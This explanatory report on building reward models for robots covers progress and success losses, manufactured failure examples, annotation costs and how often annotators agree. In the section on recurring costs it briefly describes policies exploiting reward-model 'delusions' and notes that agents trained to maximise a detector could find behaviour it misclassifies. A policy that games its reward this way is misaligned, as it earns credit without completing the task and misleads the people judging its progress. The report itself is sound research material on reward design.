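For a successful demonstration, the progress target for frame t out of T is t/T, so the fourth of eight frames gets 0.5. The model divides its prediction among ten ranges of progress, so it can represent that the task is either nearly done or barely started. Training applies cross-entropy to these ranges, and their weighted average gives the final score. The success loss is also cross-entropy, with the last frame labelled a success and all earlier frames labelled failures. A full demonstration therefore has seven failures for every success, and the team adjusts the weights to balance them.

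The preference loss trains the model to predict which of two videos better follows the instruction. A failed attempt has no obvious value of t/T, because the robot may have made progress, lost it and started again, but it is still worse than a successful demonstration of the same task. The team can therefore train on failures that nobody has scored. Robometer predicts the preference with a separate output, rather than by subtracting one score from another as in the Bradley-Terry model, so comparisons affect the progress scores only through the parts of the network that both outputs share.

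That indirect effect was still large. The team trained versions of the model with different losses and data, then tested whether each version's scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in the right order. On this test, 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship. The team also measured the average difference in final score between successes and failures.

| Training | Ranking, simulated tasks | Score gap, simulated tasks | Ranking, new real scenes | Score gap, new real scenes |
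|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With preferences, no recorded failures | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With preferences and failures | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The progress-only model tracked successful episodes well. In simulation, its scores had a correlation of 0.96 with elapsed time, as expected, since elapsed time was its training target. But a model can learn that scores rise steadily from 0 to 1 in successful videos without learning what a failed video looks like. The preference loss helped the model learn this even before the team added real failures.

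When progress is measured by the clock, the moment the operator stops recording also becomes a human label. If a task is finished at the sixth of eight frames and the operator keeps recording, that frame gets a progress target of 0.75 and is wrongly labeled a failure. To correct for this, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues looked at ten recordings from each source and set a typical finishing point by hand, which took about two minutes per source. A single correction can't fix sources where operators stopped at widely varying times, so the team used three such datasets only for comparisons. One of them has 108,118 recordings, about a tenth of the whole collection.

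### Different outcome labels on one scale

Combining datasets creates another problem when each records outcomes in its own way. Some have only successes and failures, and others give partial credit. Leng, Man and colleagues (2026), in *FLORA*, describe a labelling system from the chip maker Nvidia that converts all of these to a score from 1 to 5:

| Original label | Score |
|---|---|
| Success | 5 |
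| Failure | 1 |
| Partial success p, from 0 to 1 | 1 + round(4p) |
| Existing five-point score | Unchanged |

A half-finished task gets a score of 3. Some datasets have failure categories instead of scores, and the team converted these to scores only when the category made the outcome clear.

The conversion loses information near the ends of the scale. An attempt with partial success of 0.9 gets 1 + round(3.6) = 5, the same as a complete success. The same attempt would get a 1 in a dataset with only success and failure labels if the annotators required full completion. The training data would contain nearly identical behaviour with opposite scores, even though both sets of annotators had followed their instructions.

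Flora's reward model gives its answer as text, and training applies cross-entropy to each piece of that text. This loss takes no account of how far apart two scores are. If the label is 5 and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.5, the loss on the score is 0.69 whether the other half of the probability is on 4 or on 1. Distance comes in only afterwards, when the system calculates an average score and rescales it:

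reward = (average score − 1) / 4

An even split between 5 and 4 gives a reward of 0.875, while an even split between 5 and 1 gives 0.5.

The same model also evaluates individual moments. For this, annotators list the robot's actions in a table with start and end times, and mark each action as success, normal, suboptimal or failure. Software merges "success" with "normal" and converts the table to a label for each frame. Where two actions overlap, the more severe label applies. Any frame the annotator left out of the table counts as normal, so a missed mistake is labelled as good behaviour. A mistake keeps its label even if the robot later recovers.

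The task instructions can also reveal the label. Leng and colleagues remove words such as "failure", "retry" and "recovery" from the instructions before training on these labels. Otherwise, the model could learn to give an episode a lower score because its instruction mentions a retry, without using the video.

### Manufactured failures

People usually record demonstrations to show a robot what to do, so large collections contain many more successes than failures. The simplest way to add failures is to pair a successful video with the wrong instruction, which doesn't require an annotator to watch anything. For example, a video of a robot correctly putting an apple in a bowl counts as a failure if the instruction was to open a drawer.

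To train its reward model, the Playhouse team created a negative example from each episode with a probability of 0.33, either by swapping in an instruction from another episode or by replacing something the agent had said. The paper says that a swapped instruction "almost always" made the behaviour wrong, but gives no error rate. Some swaps will have produced false failures. Du and colleagues give examples of people phrasing the same Playhouse request differently. One person asks for a fruit from the pantry, another for the banana in the pantry, and another for the yellow object. If software swaps one of these instructions for another, bringing the banana is still correct.

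If a third of episodes received a replacement instruction, and 3% of those instructions happened to fit the video, there would be about one false failure for every hundred original episodes. That is a small number, but the errors would be most common for popular requests, because software is more likely to replace those with another version of the same request.

Robometer also uses swapped instructions. It gives every frame of the mismatched video a progress target of 0 and trains the model to prefer the video that matches. As described, the method requires only that the two instructions differ. One of its sources contains both long tasks, such as putting all the oranges in a basket, and their individual steps, such as picking up an orange. A video of the whole task paired with the instruction for one step would get zero progress, even though it shows the robot completing that step. *RoboReward*,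 whose training data Robometer also includes, has a vision-language model write instructions that a successful video does not fulfil. These can be closer to the original instruction than a random swap, but the accuracy of the labels then depends on how well that model understands the video.

Robometer also plays part of a successful video backwards. The robot reaches for a cup, lifts it, and then appears to put it back. The progress targets rise and then fall, and the model learns to prefer the original video. This gives it examples of lost progress, which are rare in demonstrations.

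A reversed video is a poor example of failure when the motion looks the same in both directions. Robometer's training data includes a set of 83 recordings of tasks such as stirring three times. A reversed recording of stirring still shows stirring, but its progress targets fall as if the robot were undoing its work. Rewinding a pause creates a milder version of this error, because the targets fall while nothing in the frames changes. Rewound videos also leave out many real accidents. A cup that slips from a gripper falls and may roll away, but a rewound video shows the gripper carrying it back to where it started.

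Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, avoid manufactured failures by training only on successes. They argue that progress has no clear meaning once a robot leaves the path that successful demonstrations follow, since a spilled liquid doesn't correspond to any stage of the task. Their model learns to predict how the scene should change over the next short interval if the task is going well. It represents both the predicted and the actual change as arrows in the network's internal description of the images, and compares their direction and length:

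reward = direction × size − 0.3 × (1 − size)

Direction is 1 when the arrows point the same way and −1 when they point opposite ways. Size is 1 when they are equally long and falls towards 0 as their lengths diverge. If the scene changes in the right direction but only half as much as predicted, size is 0.5 and the reward is 0.35. A change twice as large as predicted gets the same reward. If nothing moves, the reward is about −0.3, and if the scene changes by the right amount in the opposite direction, the reward is −1.

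This design needs no progress or failure labels, but someone must still correctly identify the demonstrations as successes. If unfinished demonstrations like those in the sketching project entered the training data as successes, the model would learn to predict their mistakes as the correct next step. It could also give low rewards to a robot that completes the task by a valid route missing from the demonstrations, because it compares each movement with a single predicted change.

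## What does the labelling cost?

One round of labelling costs the product of four numbers, plus overheads:

cost = episodes × minutes of work per episode × annotators per episode × hourly pay ÷ 60 + training + checking

A project that needs several rounds of labelling needs this much annotator time for each round. The minutes count how long the annotator works, which can differ from the length of the video. Someone looking only for the moment of success may skim a five-minute recording in two minutes, while someone marking every small mistake may spend longer on a ten-second clip.

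The dollar figures below assume pay of US$20 an hour, a round number chosen for easy arithmetic rather than a published wage. At that rate, if two annotators each spend 1.5 minutes on each of 1,000 episodes, the work takes 50 hours and costs $1,000, excluding the cost of training the annotators and checking their labels.

### Minutes of work per minute of video

Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, measured how long four kinds of progress label take. Twelve annotators each produced one annotation per recording for 100 robot recordings. Two reviewers then judged together whether each annotation followed the written rules or needed revision.

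| What annotators provide | Minutes of work per minute of video | Accepted without revision |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical progress scores | 2.6 | 76% |
| Intervals of poor execution | 1.4 | 90% |
| The end of each subtask | 1.1 | 96% |
| Subtask ends and intervals of poor execution | 1.5 | 90% |

Numerical scores took longest and needed the most revision. If annotators redid every rejected annotation from scratch, and the new annotations passed at the same rate, each accepted minute of video would take 3.4 minutes to label with numerical scores and 1.7 with the combined marks. The description omits how the team divided the four kinds of label among the annotators, so part of the gap could come from differences between annotators.

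Subtask boundaries were the quickest labels in Cao and colleagues' study, but they were the slower option in *ARM* (2026). *ARM* compared them with three-way labels for progress, regression or no change, using five annotators. Annotators finished 250 samples in an eight-hour shift with the three-way labels and 100 with subtask boundaries, or about 1.9 minutes per sample against 4.8. *ARM* attributes the difference to the work of locating each boundary precisely. Labelling time probably depends more on how exact the marks must be than on which kind of mark is used.

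Sparse marks can be very quick to make. In *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026), three annotators marked where a robot retried part of a task, and none took more than 30 minutes to mark the 30 recordings of each task.

*RoboGaze* (2026) describes a much slower kind of annotation. Its annotators marked events in robot videos generated by a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, in this case as video. They watched each clip once for the gist and again for possible events, then went through each event at reduced speed to set its start and end to a tenth of a second. They also described each event and rated its severity. One pass took about 24 times the length of the clip. These are not success labels, but they indicate what very detailed marking costs. At this rate, a 20-second episode would take eight minutes and cost $2.67, compared with 30 seconds and 17 cents for Cao and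 colleagues' combined marks.

### What a few marks can train

Cao and colleagues wanted a progress score for every frame without asking people for numbers. Their software calculates it from the subtask ends and the intervals of poor execution:

progress = (completed subtasks + progress on the current subtask) ÷ total subtasks

One task is to assemble a model aeroplane in nine subtasks, the seventh of which is inserting a screw. In one recording, the robot loses the screw after 8.3 seconds, starts making progress again at about 27 seconds and finishes the insertion at 37 seconds. The annotator marks the failed stretch, the end of the subtask and its successful outcome. The software then raises progress on the subtask to 0.88, drops it to 0 when the robot loses the screw, and raises it to 1 during the recovery. The six earlier subtasks still count as complete, so progress on the whole task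 never falls below 6/9. If the robot had held on to the screw but kept misaligning it, progress would have risen at one-twentieth of the normal rate.

Labellers would have missed the lost screw if they had marked only the ends of subtasks. They would have caught it by marking only poor execution, but that would have reset the whole task to zero.

The value of 0.88 depends on two settings for this subtask: how far an attempt can get before failing, and how quickly a robot can get that far. The team chose both by comparing successful demonstrations with deliberate failures in more than 20 trials. The 1.5 minutes of work per minute of video does not include this preparation.

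To see whether the resulting scores make better training data, the team tested three versions of Robometer, the reward model described in the previous section. One was the released model. The team trained the other two on the same aeroplane and toy-car assembly tasks, one with Robometer's original progress targets and the other with the scores calculated from human marks.

| Version | Ranks good execution above poor, aeroplane | Same, car | Dips at failures and recovers, aeroplane | Same, car |
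|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 69.0% | 44.5% | 57.9% | 68.5% |
| Original targets | 63.9% | 76.0% | 59.7% | 49.3% |
| Scores from human marks | 83.8% | 87.0% | 70.2% | 84.9% |

The ranking columns compare a well-executed moment with a poorly executed one from the same subtask in another episode, so guessing would get 50%. Guessing would do better on the dip test, which looks for the lowest score in the three seconds after a failure begins. The model gives about one score a second, so that window holds about three scores. If all the scores were random, the lowest of those three would be below both the score before the failure and the score after recovery 60% of the time. The aeroplane results for the first two versions are therefore close to chance.

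The human marks improved every result, although the ranking test used only 12 poorly executed moments per task. The experiment did not include a model trained on numerical scores from annotators, so it shows that the cheaper marks are useful, but not whether the more expensive scores would have produced a better or worse model.

Cao and colleagues also built their own reward model, Grana, and first trained it on 200 mostly short tasks. They then adapted it to each assembly task with either 15 or 100 labelled recordings, each three to five minutes long. If a typical recording lasts four minutes, annotating 15 takes about 1.5 hours ($30) and annotating 100 takes about 10 hours ($200).

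| Reward model | Aeroplane, 15 recordings | Aeroplane, 100 | Car, 15 recordings | Car, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grana without the earlier training | 0.382 | 0.311 | 0.502 | 0.445 |
| Grana with the earlier training | 0.308 | 0.262 | 0.394 | 0.319 |

The figures are root-mean-square errors measured in subtasks, so 0.3 is about a third of a subtask. With the earlier training, 15 recordings gave results at least as good as 100 without it. This saves work on each new task, but someone first had to label the 200 earlier tasks, which is only worthwhile if the model is used for many more.

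The team then used Grana's scores to decide which recorded actions a robot should imitate most. After the first round, the robot succeeded in 7 of 12 trials on each assembly task, compared with 5 of 12 when it imitated all actions equally. With so few trials, it isn't possible to say how much an extra hour of labelling improves the policy.

In the same paper, scoring a recording once per second with a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, cost about $38.08 in fees. The recordings averaged 340 seconds. At 1.5 minutes of work per minute of video, a person would need 8.5 minutes to mark a recording of that length, which would cost $2.83 at the assumed wage. The annotator would have to earn about $270 an hour for the costs to match.

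### From 15 hours of video to 30,000

The reward-sketching project shows how little labelling a narrow task can need. Cabi and colleagues had 894 sketched episodes for lifting a green object, 1,201 for stacking it on a red one and 585 for lifting a cloth. Each episode lasted up to 20 seconds, so the total was at most about 15 hours of video. The team used it to train reward models that scored a store of over 400 hours. For each task, the sketches covered 1.6% to 3.2% of the episodes in the relevant dataset.

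One annotator can reportedly label hundreds of frames a minute. At 200 frames a minute, a full episode takes one minute to sketch, and all 2,680 sketches take about 45 hours, or $900 at the assumed wage. At 400 frames a minute, the cost would be half that. The robot recordings were a much larger investment, since robots cannot collect real-world experience faster than real time.

Cabi and colleagues' USB experiment used even fewer labels. The team sketched 100 demonstrations before training began, and the annotator added 65 ± 10 sketches while the robot practised. Within eight hours, the robot was inserting the key more than 80% of the time. Each episode lasted 15 seconds, so the sketches covered about 40 minutes of video in total.

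But those 65 sketches came one every seven minutes on average. An annotator who had to stay available all day would be paid for eight hours but sketch for perhaps one. The minutes in the cost formula should include this waiting time unless the annotator can do something else in the meantime.

People labelled 101,789 episodes of Du and colleagues' robot data for each of six gear tasks, which makes 610,734 sets of labels. An annotator may be able to label all six tasks in one viewing, because they can see what happened to each gear. In that case, each minute of work per episode adds about 1,700 hours, or $34,000. If each task needs its own viewing, each minute per viewing adds six times as much.

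The largest collection is from the Playhouse. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes. At five minutes each, the episodes contain about 30,400 hours of video. An average of 1.2 annotators marked each one, so watching everything at normal speed would take about 36,500 hours. That is a year of full-time work for about 18 people, and would cost about $730,000 at $20 an hour.

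The paper does not report how long the annotators worked. They could skip through the recordings, but they had to stop to place marks. If they averaged four minutes per episode instead of five, the total would fall by about 7,300 hours, or $146,000.

### Recorded and live judgement

DeepMind also compared the cost of labelling recordings with that of having people judge agents live. Live evaluation used about 2,200 five-minute sessions per agent, or 183 hours. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that the Standardised Test Suite, which uses labelled recordings, needed less than a sixth of the human hours. That would be at most about 30 hours per agent, or $600 instead of $3,700.

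The published figures suggest that most of the time saving came from judging fewer attempts. People gave about 3.5 instructions per live session, so 2,200 sessions contained about 7,700 attempts, which took 1.4 minutes each. The test suite used 1,600 recordings per agent, which took roughly 1.1 minutes each if the total was 30 hours. Because every agent faced the same 160 scenarios, the team may have needed fewer attempts to compare them reliably. The paper instead attributes the saving to the speed of skipping through a video, compared with thinking of an instruction and playing through a session.

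The team only had to choose the scenarios once, going through a month of recordings to find ten for each of 16 categories. With this suite, it could evaluate 5.5 times as many agents per month with 25% fewer annotators, and it went on to test more than 500. At 30 hours each, 500 agents would require 15,000 hours of labelling. A test that needs less labelling per agent can therefore still take many hours in total if researchers run it more often.

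### Training, checking and rejected recordings

*RoboGaze* gives a full breakdown of its 456 annotator-hours for 914 clips:

| Stage | Hours |
|---|---|
| Training and calibrating seven annotators | 49 |
| Two labelling passes over every clip | 245 |
| Resolving differences | 49 |
| Three passes by senior annotators over 180 clips | 72 |
| Human audit of two methods on 180 clips | 41 |

One pass over every clip would have taken about 122 hours, so the whole project took almost four times as many hours as a single set of labels. Some of the extra work, particularly the final audit, was for the benchmark rather than the labels. Even without the audit, a budget based on one pass would have been far too low.

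The median clip took 5 minutes to label per pass, but the mean was 8 because a few clips were much longer than the rest. Clips over 40 seconds made up 14% of the total but took nearly half of the labelling time. A budget estimated from a handful of typical clips would therefore be too low.

The most thorough checking was done on recordings of computer-use agents rather than robots. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected recordings, some 100 steps long, of agents operating websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people independently labelled each of the 1,128 recordings. They reviewed every screenshot, action and piece of the agent's reasoning, and wrote down why they judged each attempt a success or failure. Two senior reviewers then discussed the 282 recordings on which the annotators disagreed. The team discarded 109 recordings for quality problems and later rechecked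 a difficult subset.

All this took roughly 800 hours, or 47 minutes and about $16 for each of the 1,019 recordings that remained. This isn't a direct estimate for robot videos, which may be quicker to judge because they contain no written reasoning. But the time required explains why nobody checks training data this way at the largest scale. At 47 minutes each, the Playhouse episodes would have needed about 286,000 hours.

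Sorting recordings takes time, even if they never receive a detailed label. *Event2Reward* (2026) reports that people inspected about 100,000 raw recordings of real robots. At ten seconds per recording, that would take about 280 hours. Ten annotators then labelled 8,146 recordings from RoboArena, with one person per recording. The team audited every recording in certain categories, such as those where the robot made a mistake and recovered, and random samples of the others.

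Reference episodes are a smaller continuing expense. These episodes have trusted labels, and DeepMind mixed them into its annotators' work to measure the annotators' accuracy. If 5% of the episodes an annotator sees are reference episodes, one hour in twenty produces no new labels. Someone also has to establish the trusted labels.

### Why the cost recurs

Training a robot produces new behaviour to label, whereas the same labelled photographs can be used to train many image classifiers. In Cabi and colleagues' stacking task, the first policy picked up the green block and dropped it, the second tried to place it on the red one, and the third succeeded. Nobody could label the second policy's particular mistakes in advance, because there were no recordings of them until that policy existed.

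The reward model sometimes gives those unfamiliar mistakes high scores, which Cabi and colleagues call "delusions". When a policy began to exploit a delusion, an annotator sketched rewards for some of the episodes that showed it, and the team retrained the reward model and then the policy. Each task typically needed two or three of these cycles. The 2,680 sketches cover all the cycles, so a single round would have needed fewer sketches but left some of the delusions in place.

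The Playhouse team measured how much extra labelling a second round of training took in a tower-building experiment. Annotators first marked 55,000 episodes in which people gave instructions to an agent. The team used the resulting reward model to train an improved agent, collected and marked another 66,000 episodes with that agent, and trained again. The second improved agent scored better than people on the task.

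If these episodes also lasted five minutes and one annotator watched each at normal speed, the two rounds would have taken about 4,600 and 5,500 hours and cost about $200,000 in total, for one kind of task. The people giving the instructions had to be there in real time, which adds about the same number of hours. The second round was no cheaper than the first, even though the team kept the old labels and added new ones.

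A change in the surroundings can also create new labelling work. Du and colleagues tested their gear detectors on video from a different camera. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on true successes and the accuracy on true failures, so guessing scores 50%. A detector built for inserting the large gear fell from 99.1% to 50.9%. On the same task, the version based on Flamingo, which had learned from a much wider range of images, fell only from 95.0% to 89.7%. Du and colleagues say that relabelling for every such change "quickly becomes impractical". Recording from several cameras at the start would avoid some of this work, because the same label applies to every view.

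A new robot does not necessarily require a full new set of labels either. Cao and colleagues adapted Grana to a second robot with 10 labelled recordings of the aeroplane task. At four minutes each, those would take about 40 minutes to mark. The typical error on the new robot was 0.45 of a subtask, higher than on the original robot but lower than for the three other reward models they tested.

Du and colleagues also found that detectors trained on old labels can work on new policies. On familiar tasks, their Playhouse detectors reached about 85% balanced accuracy on agents that were missing from the training data, which was no worse than on new recordings of agents that were in it. On unfamiliar tasks, accuracy fell to 59% for the Flamingo detector and to chance for the specialised one. The training data was very large, which probably made it harder for a new agent to do something completely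 unfamiliar. The test did not include agents trained to maximise the detector's scores. Such agents would be more likely to find behaviour that the detector misclassifies, and people would then have to label it.

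## How often do annotators disagree about completion, and why?

A second label for an episode costs as much as the first, so many projects pay for only one. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* averaged 1.2 annotators per episode, so at most a fifth of its Playhouse episodes had a second label to compare with the first. Few published figures show how much people agree about robot task completion, and those few use different measures. The same labels can look reliable or poor depending on the measure.

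### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of episodes to which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it is misleading when one label is rare. If a robot completes only 5 of 100 attempts, an annotator who labels every attempt a failure without watching will agree with a careful colleague on 95 of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance if they gave out their labels at random, in the same proportions as before:

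kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the product of the two annotators' shares of success labels plus the product of their shares of failure labels. The careful annotator labels 5% as successes and the careless one labels none, so chance agreement is 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. The observed agreement is also 0.95, so kappa is 0.

Now suppose that two annotators, A and B, both watch the videos and agree on 90 of 100 episodes. Kappa depends on how many of the episodes they call successes:

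| | Each calls 90% successes | Each calls 50% successes |
|---|---|---|
| Both say success | 85 | 45 |
| Both say failure | 5 | 45 |
| Only A says success | 5 | 5 |
| Only B says success | 5 | 5 |
| Chance agreement | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb that a kappa above 0.6 is acceptable and one above 0.8 is strong. By that rule, the two annotators who call 90% of episodes successes don't reach acceptable agreement, even though they disagree no more often than the other pair. The guide also describes Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators.

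A low kappa of this kind is a useful warning about robot labels, although researchers sometimes treat it as a quirk of the formula. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether language models follow written rules, attributes its low kappas to most responses being compliant, and relies on comparing kappas rather than on their absolute level. If A and B each call 90 of 100 robot episodes successes and B confirms 85 of A's successes, B confirms only 5 of A's 10 failures. B then disputes half of A's failure labels, which a reward model has to learn from. Reporting agreement separately for each label would show this more directly than kappa does.

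Kappa is undefined when all raters give every item the same label. This happened in *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026), a study of computer-use agents, where human reviewers and an automatic evaluator marked every sampled task in the Chrome browser as a failure. Chance agreement was therefore 1, which makes the denominator in the kappa formula zero.

Annotators can agree and still be wrong, so researchers also calculate each annotator's balanced accuracy on reference episodes, whose correct labels are known. If two annotators each label 90% of successes and 90% of failures correctly, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 82% of episodes. With equal numbers of successes and failures, their kappa would be 0.64. In practice, the same awkward camera angle can mislead both annotators, which raises their agreement without making either more accurate.

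### What the robot studies found

The most direct figure comes from *PROVE* (2026), which evaluates simulated robots that move around and handle objects. One annotator judged each attempt from the instruction, the initial scene and several camera views of the final state, with a full replay available for ambiguous cases. A second annotator independently relabelled 1,000 randomly chosen attempts and agreed with the first on 95.4% of them (95% interval 93.9% to 96.5%). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.91 if half of those attempts were successes, but about 0.74 if only one in ten were.

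If the two annotators were equally accurate and made independent errors, 95.4% agreement would mean that each got about 2.4% of the labels wrong. The true rate could be higher, because episodes that they both got wrong count as agreement. The conditions also favoured agreement, since the main annotator followed a fixed rubric about physical completion and the final views usually had to show only where things ended up. A single pair of annotators can't show how much agreement would vary among other people.

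Judging was harder in DeepMind's Standardised Test Suite, where people had improvised the instructions and some called for a spoken answer. Its annotators reached close to 90% balanced accuracy on reference episodes. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* concludes from this that rating errors add little variance to the results. But errors can also shift the scores. If annotators got 10% of successes and 10% of failures wrong, an agent that always succeeded would score 90% and one that always failed would score 10%. The ranking of agents would stay the same, but every gap between their scores would shrink by a fifth.

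The errors were probably less evenly split than that. People who attempted the same scenarios succeeded about 73% of the time on average, and experts succeeded close to 100% of the time, although the paper doesn't include the data behind the expert figure. If annotators had marked a tenth of all successes as failures, experts couldn't have scored much above 90%. Either most of the mistakes were false successes, or annotators rarely marked a cleanly completed attempt as a failure.

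To find out why the average was so far below the experts' score, the DeepMind team reviewed 100 human attempts that annotators had marked as failures:

| Cause of the failure label | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The player made no attempt | 25 |
| The player was imprecise or inattentive | 19 |
| The player ran out of time | 13 |
| The player couldn't control the avatar | 2 |
| The annotator marked a success as a failure by mistake | 11 |
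| The annotator was strict about the criteria | 15 |
| The outcome was ambiguous | 15 |

Players caused 59 of the failures, and 41 came from how annotators judged the attempts. The team reviewed only failure labels, so the table can't show how often annotators passed an attempt that had failed. That error is more harmful in training, and the team could check for it just as easily by reviewing 100 success labels.

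People also agree fairly well about how neatly a robot did a task, at least with clear criteria. For *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers sorted 908 successful attempts into high, medium and low quality, with a kappa of 0.85. Some criteria set numerical limits. For example, when the task was to move one object near another, a medium grade allowed at most one collision or one drop. But every attempt had already counted as a success, so the kappa doesn't measure agreement about completion.

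In *Eval-Actions* (2026), ten experts scored each recorded attempt from 1 to 10. Each expert's ranking of the attempts correlated with the consensus of the other nine at 0.91 on average. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between attempts, was 0.88 for a single expert and 0.99 for the average of all ten. This version of the measure falls if one expert consistently scores higher than another, so the experts must have used the scale in similar ways.

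By contrast, the annotators who drew reward sketches for Cabi and colleagues agreed on how moments ranked against each other but used the scale inconsistently. Their only fixed point was the green zone for a completed task, so they had to decide for themselves how high to score a half-finished stack. The experts in *Eval-Actions* had criteria for smoothness, collisions and efficiency, and they were told whether the task had succeeded. Knowing the outcome must account for some of their agreement, because they did not have to judge success themselves, as annotators giving success labels do.

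Humans verified the labels in the *RoboReward* benchmark, but the process doesn't measure how often annotators agree. An annotator saw a proposed score and confirmed or rejected it, and the team discarded every rejected example. Someone who sees a 4 may accept it even if they would have chosen a 3. Discarding the rejected examples also removes some cases where people would have disagreed, so labels for ordinary robot recordings are likely to be less consistent than the benchmark's.

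### Figures from computer use

Research on computer-use agents has produced more agreement figures than robotics research, though the two settings are only loosely comparable. On a computer, a saved file is either there or not, and no gripper blocks the view, but the recordings can be long and full of text.

In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a second annotator independently label 30% of the recordings from three agents. Both annotators worked from a written list of requirements, and a task counted as complete only if the agent met all of them.

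| Agent | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 97.7% | 0.88 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 89.2% | 0.77 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 98.6% | 0.86 |

OpenCUA-72B has the highest raw agreement but not the highest kappa, which would make sense if annotators called only about 5% of its recordings successes. The other two rows may be unreliable because, after rounding, they match the figures the paper gives elsewhere for agreement between people and a language model, on 43 and 37 tasks. Two matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so one set of figures may appear in both tables by mistake.

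In *Hippo* (2026), two annotators agreed on 195 of 200 recordings of web agents (97.5%), slightly less often than the annotators of OpenCUA-72B. But their kappa was higher, at 0.95, because the sample had equal numbers of recordings that an automatic judge had passed and failed. If only 5% of the recordings had been successes, the same rate of agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.74.

The lowest figure comes from the study with the most careful labelling. Sun and colleagues assigned three annotators to each recording, and the three split on 25% of recordings. In a split, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so two annotators agreed about 83% of the time on average. Given the final dataset's 43% success rate, that corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.66. Other annotators had screened out ambiguous instructions before any agent ran, but this evidently didn't prevent disagreement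 about what the agent had done.

These studies use similar recordings and labels, yet their kappas range from about 0.66 to 0.95. A robotics team therefore can't assume a typical level of agreement and would need to measure it on its own episodes.

### What makes completion unclear

Six things commonly cause disagreement. Some lead to slips, and others are real ambiguity.

**Vague words.** Suppose the instruction is to set a cup down "near" someone, and one annotator accepts anything within one metre while another accepts two. They will disagree only about cups that land between one and two metres away. The same two annotators will therefore always agree about an agent that always brings the cup within arm's reach, and usually disagree about one that tends to stop at a metre and a half. This may partly explain why experts scored so well in the Playhouse, since a clean attempt leaves little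 room for disagreement.

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* also lists disagreements about colour, most often shades of pink and off-white, as a main source of ambiguity. The simulator's files might record the designers' name for an object's colour, but that wouldn't settle what the person giving the instruction meant by "the pink one".

**Partial completion.** An example is the potted plant lying on its side, which led some Playhouse annotators to fail a whole row of objects.

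A scale with more levels helps but doesn't remove the problem. In the five-level scale of *RoboReward*, a 4 means that the robot missed "a single minor requirement", and a 3 means that it violated a major requirement or several requirements. If one plant in a row is on its side, annotators no longer have to decide whether the whole task failed, but they do have to decide whether the error is minor. Disagreements matter less, because a 3 and a 4 are closer together than a success and a failure. The team chose five levels over a continuous score partly because they are easier for people to annotate consistently.

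Labelling rules differ on whether a success counts if the robot later undoes it. If a robot puts a cup on a shelf and then knocks it off, the attempt is still a success under the Standardised Test Suite's rule. Hu and colleagues told their annotators to count a requirement as failed if a later step undid it. The annotators in *PROVE* judged mainly from the final views, so they would normally see only the cup on the floor.

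Both labels are defensible unless the instructions say how to label a trial in which the cup falls. With such a rule, an annotator who stops watching before the fall has made a mistake, and a second annotator who watches to the end will catch it.

Annotators can mislabel an execution by overlooking the route the robot took. In one execution from *RoboInF* (2026), a benchmark of how faithfully robots follow instructions, the left gripper carries a bottle around the left side of a divider. If the instruction names the gripper and the side, carrying the bottle around the right side is a failure, even though the final picture may look the same.

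Judging completion is harder when the instruction doesn't say how to do the task. Some Playhouse annotators marked an attempt as failed because the player typed an unnecessary message in the chat. A request to move an object doesn't forbid typing, so the label depends on how strict the annotator is.

Computer-use researchers have written rules for such cases, but the rules differ. Sun and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the agent didn't obtain or verify it through the environment. Hu and colleagues accept a different route from the one named in a requirement, as long as the record shows that the agent reached the same end state. Both rules are reasonable, since the stricter one keeps a lucky guess from counting as competence and the looser one avoids penalising an agent for finding a shortcut. An annotator who correctly followed one project's rule could therefore give systematically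 different labels from the other project's annotators.

A third kind of disagreement arises when the gripper hides the moment that shows whether the task was completed. Only another camera view or a later frame can settle it. Rewatching the clip, which would correct a slip, won't help, and neither will a more precise definition of completion.

Counting tasks in the Playhouse had a similar problem. Some objects were out of sight unless the player explored the room, so an annotator watching the player give a number may not have seen every object either. Two annotators who have to guess whether the number is right will disagree about half the time. The audit in *Hippo* had a separate category for inconclusive recordings, which at least keeps such cases apart from clear successes and failures.

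Annotators can agree that a robot succeeded but mark different moments. People can be very precise when the event is clear. The annotator in *RoboInF* marked when contacts between objects happened, then marked 16 recordings again at least a day later without seeing the original marks. Over 24 contacts, the two sets of marks differed by an average of 0.052 seconds, about half a time step at the ten steps per second used in *RoboCat*. Two people would probably differ more than this one annotator did between sessions.

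The moment of success can be much harder to identify than the moment of contact. Suppose a robot lowers a ball onto a tray. The ball touches the tray at 39.6 seconds, the robot lets go at 40.0, and the ball stops rolling at 41.2. Annotators could reasonably mark any of these as the moment of success, and the labels for the 16 time steps between the first and last depend on which one they choose. A mark at 43 seconds would be a mistake, since it comes after all three events.

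### Is every disagreement an error?

If the task definition determines whether an episode succeeded, two annotators who give it opposite labels can't both be right. Treating all disagreement as error therefore means assuming that task definitions are complete and that the video shows everything they refer to.

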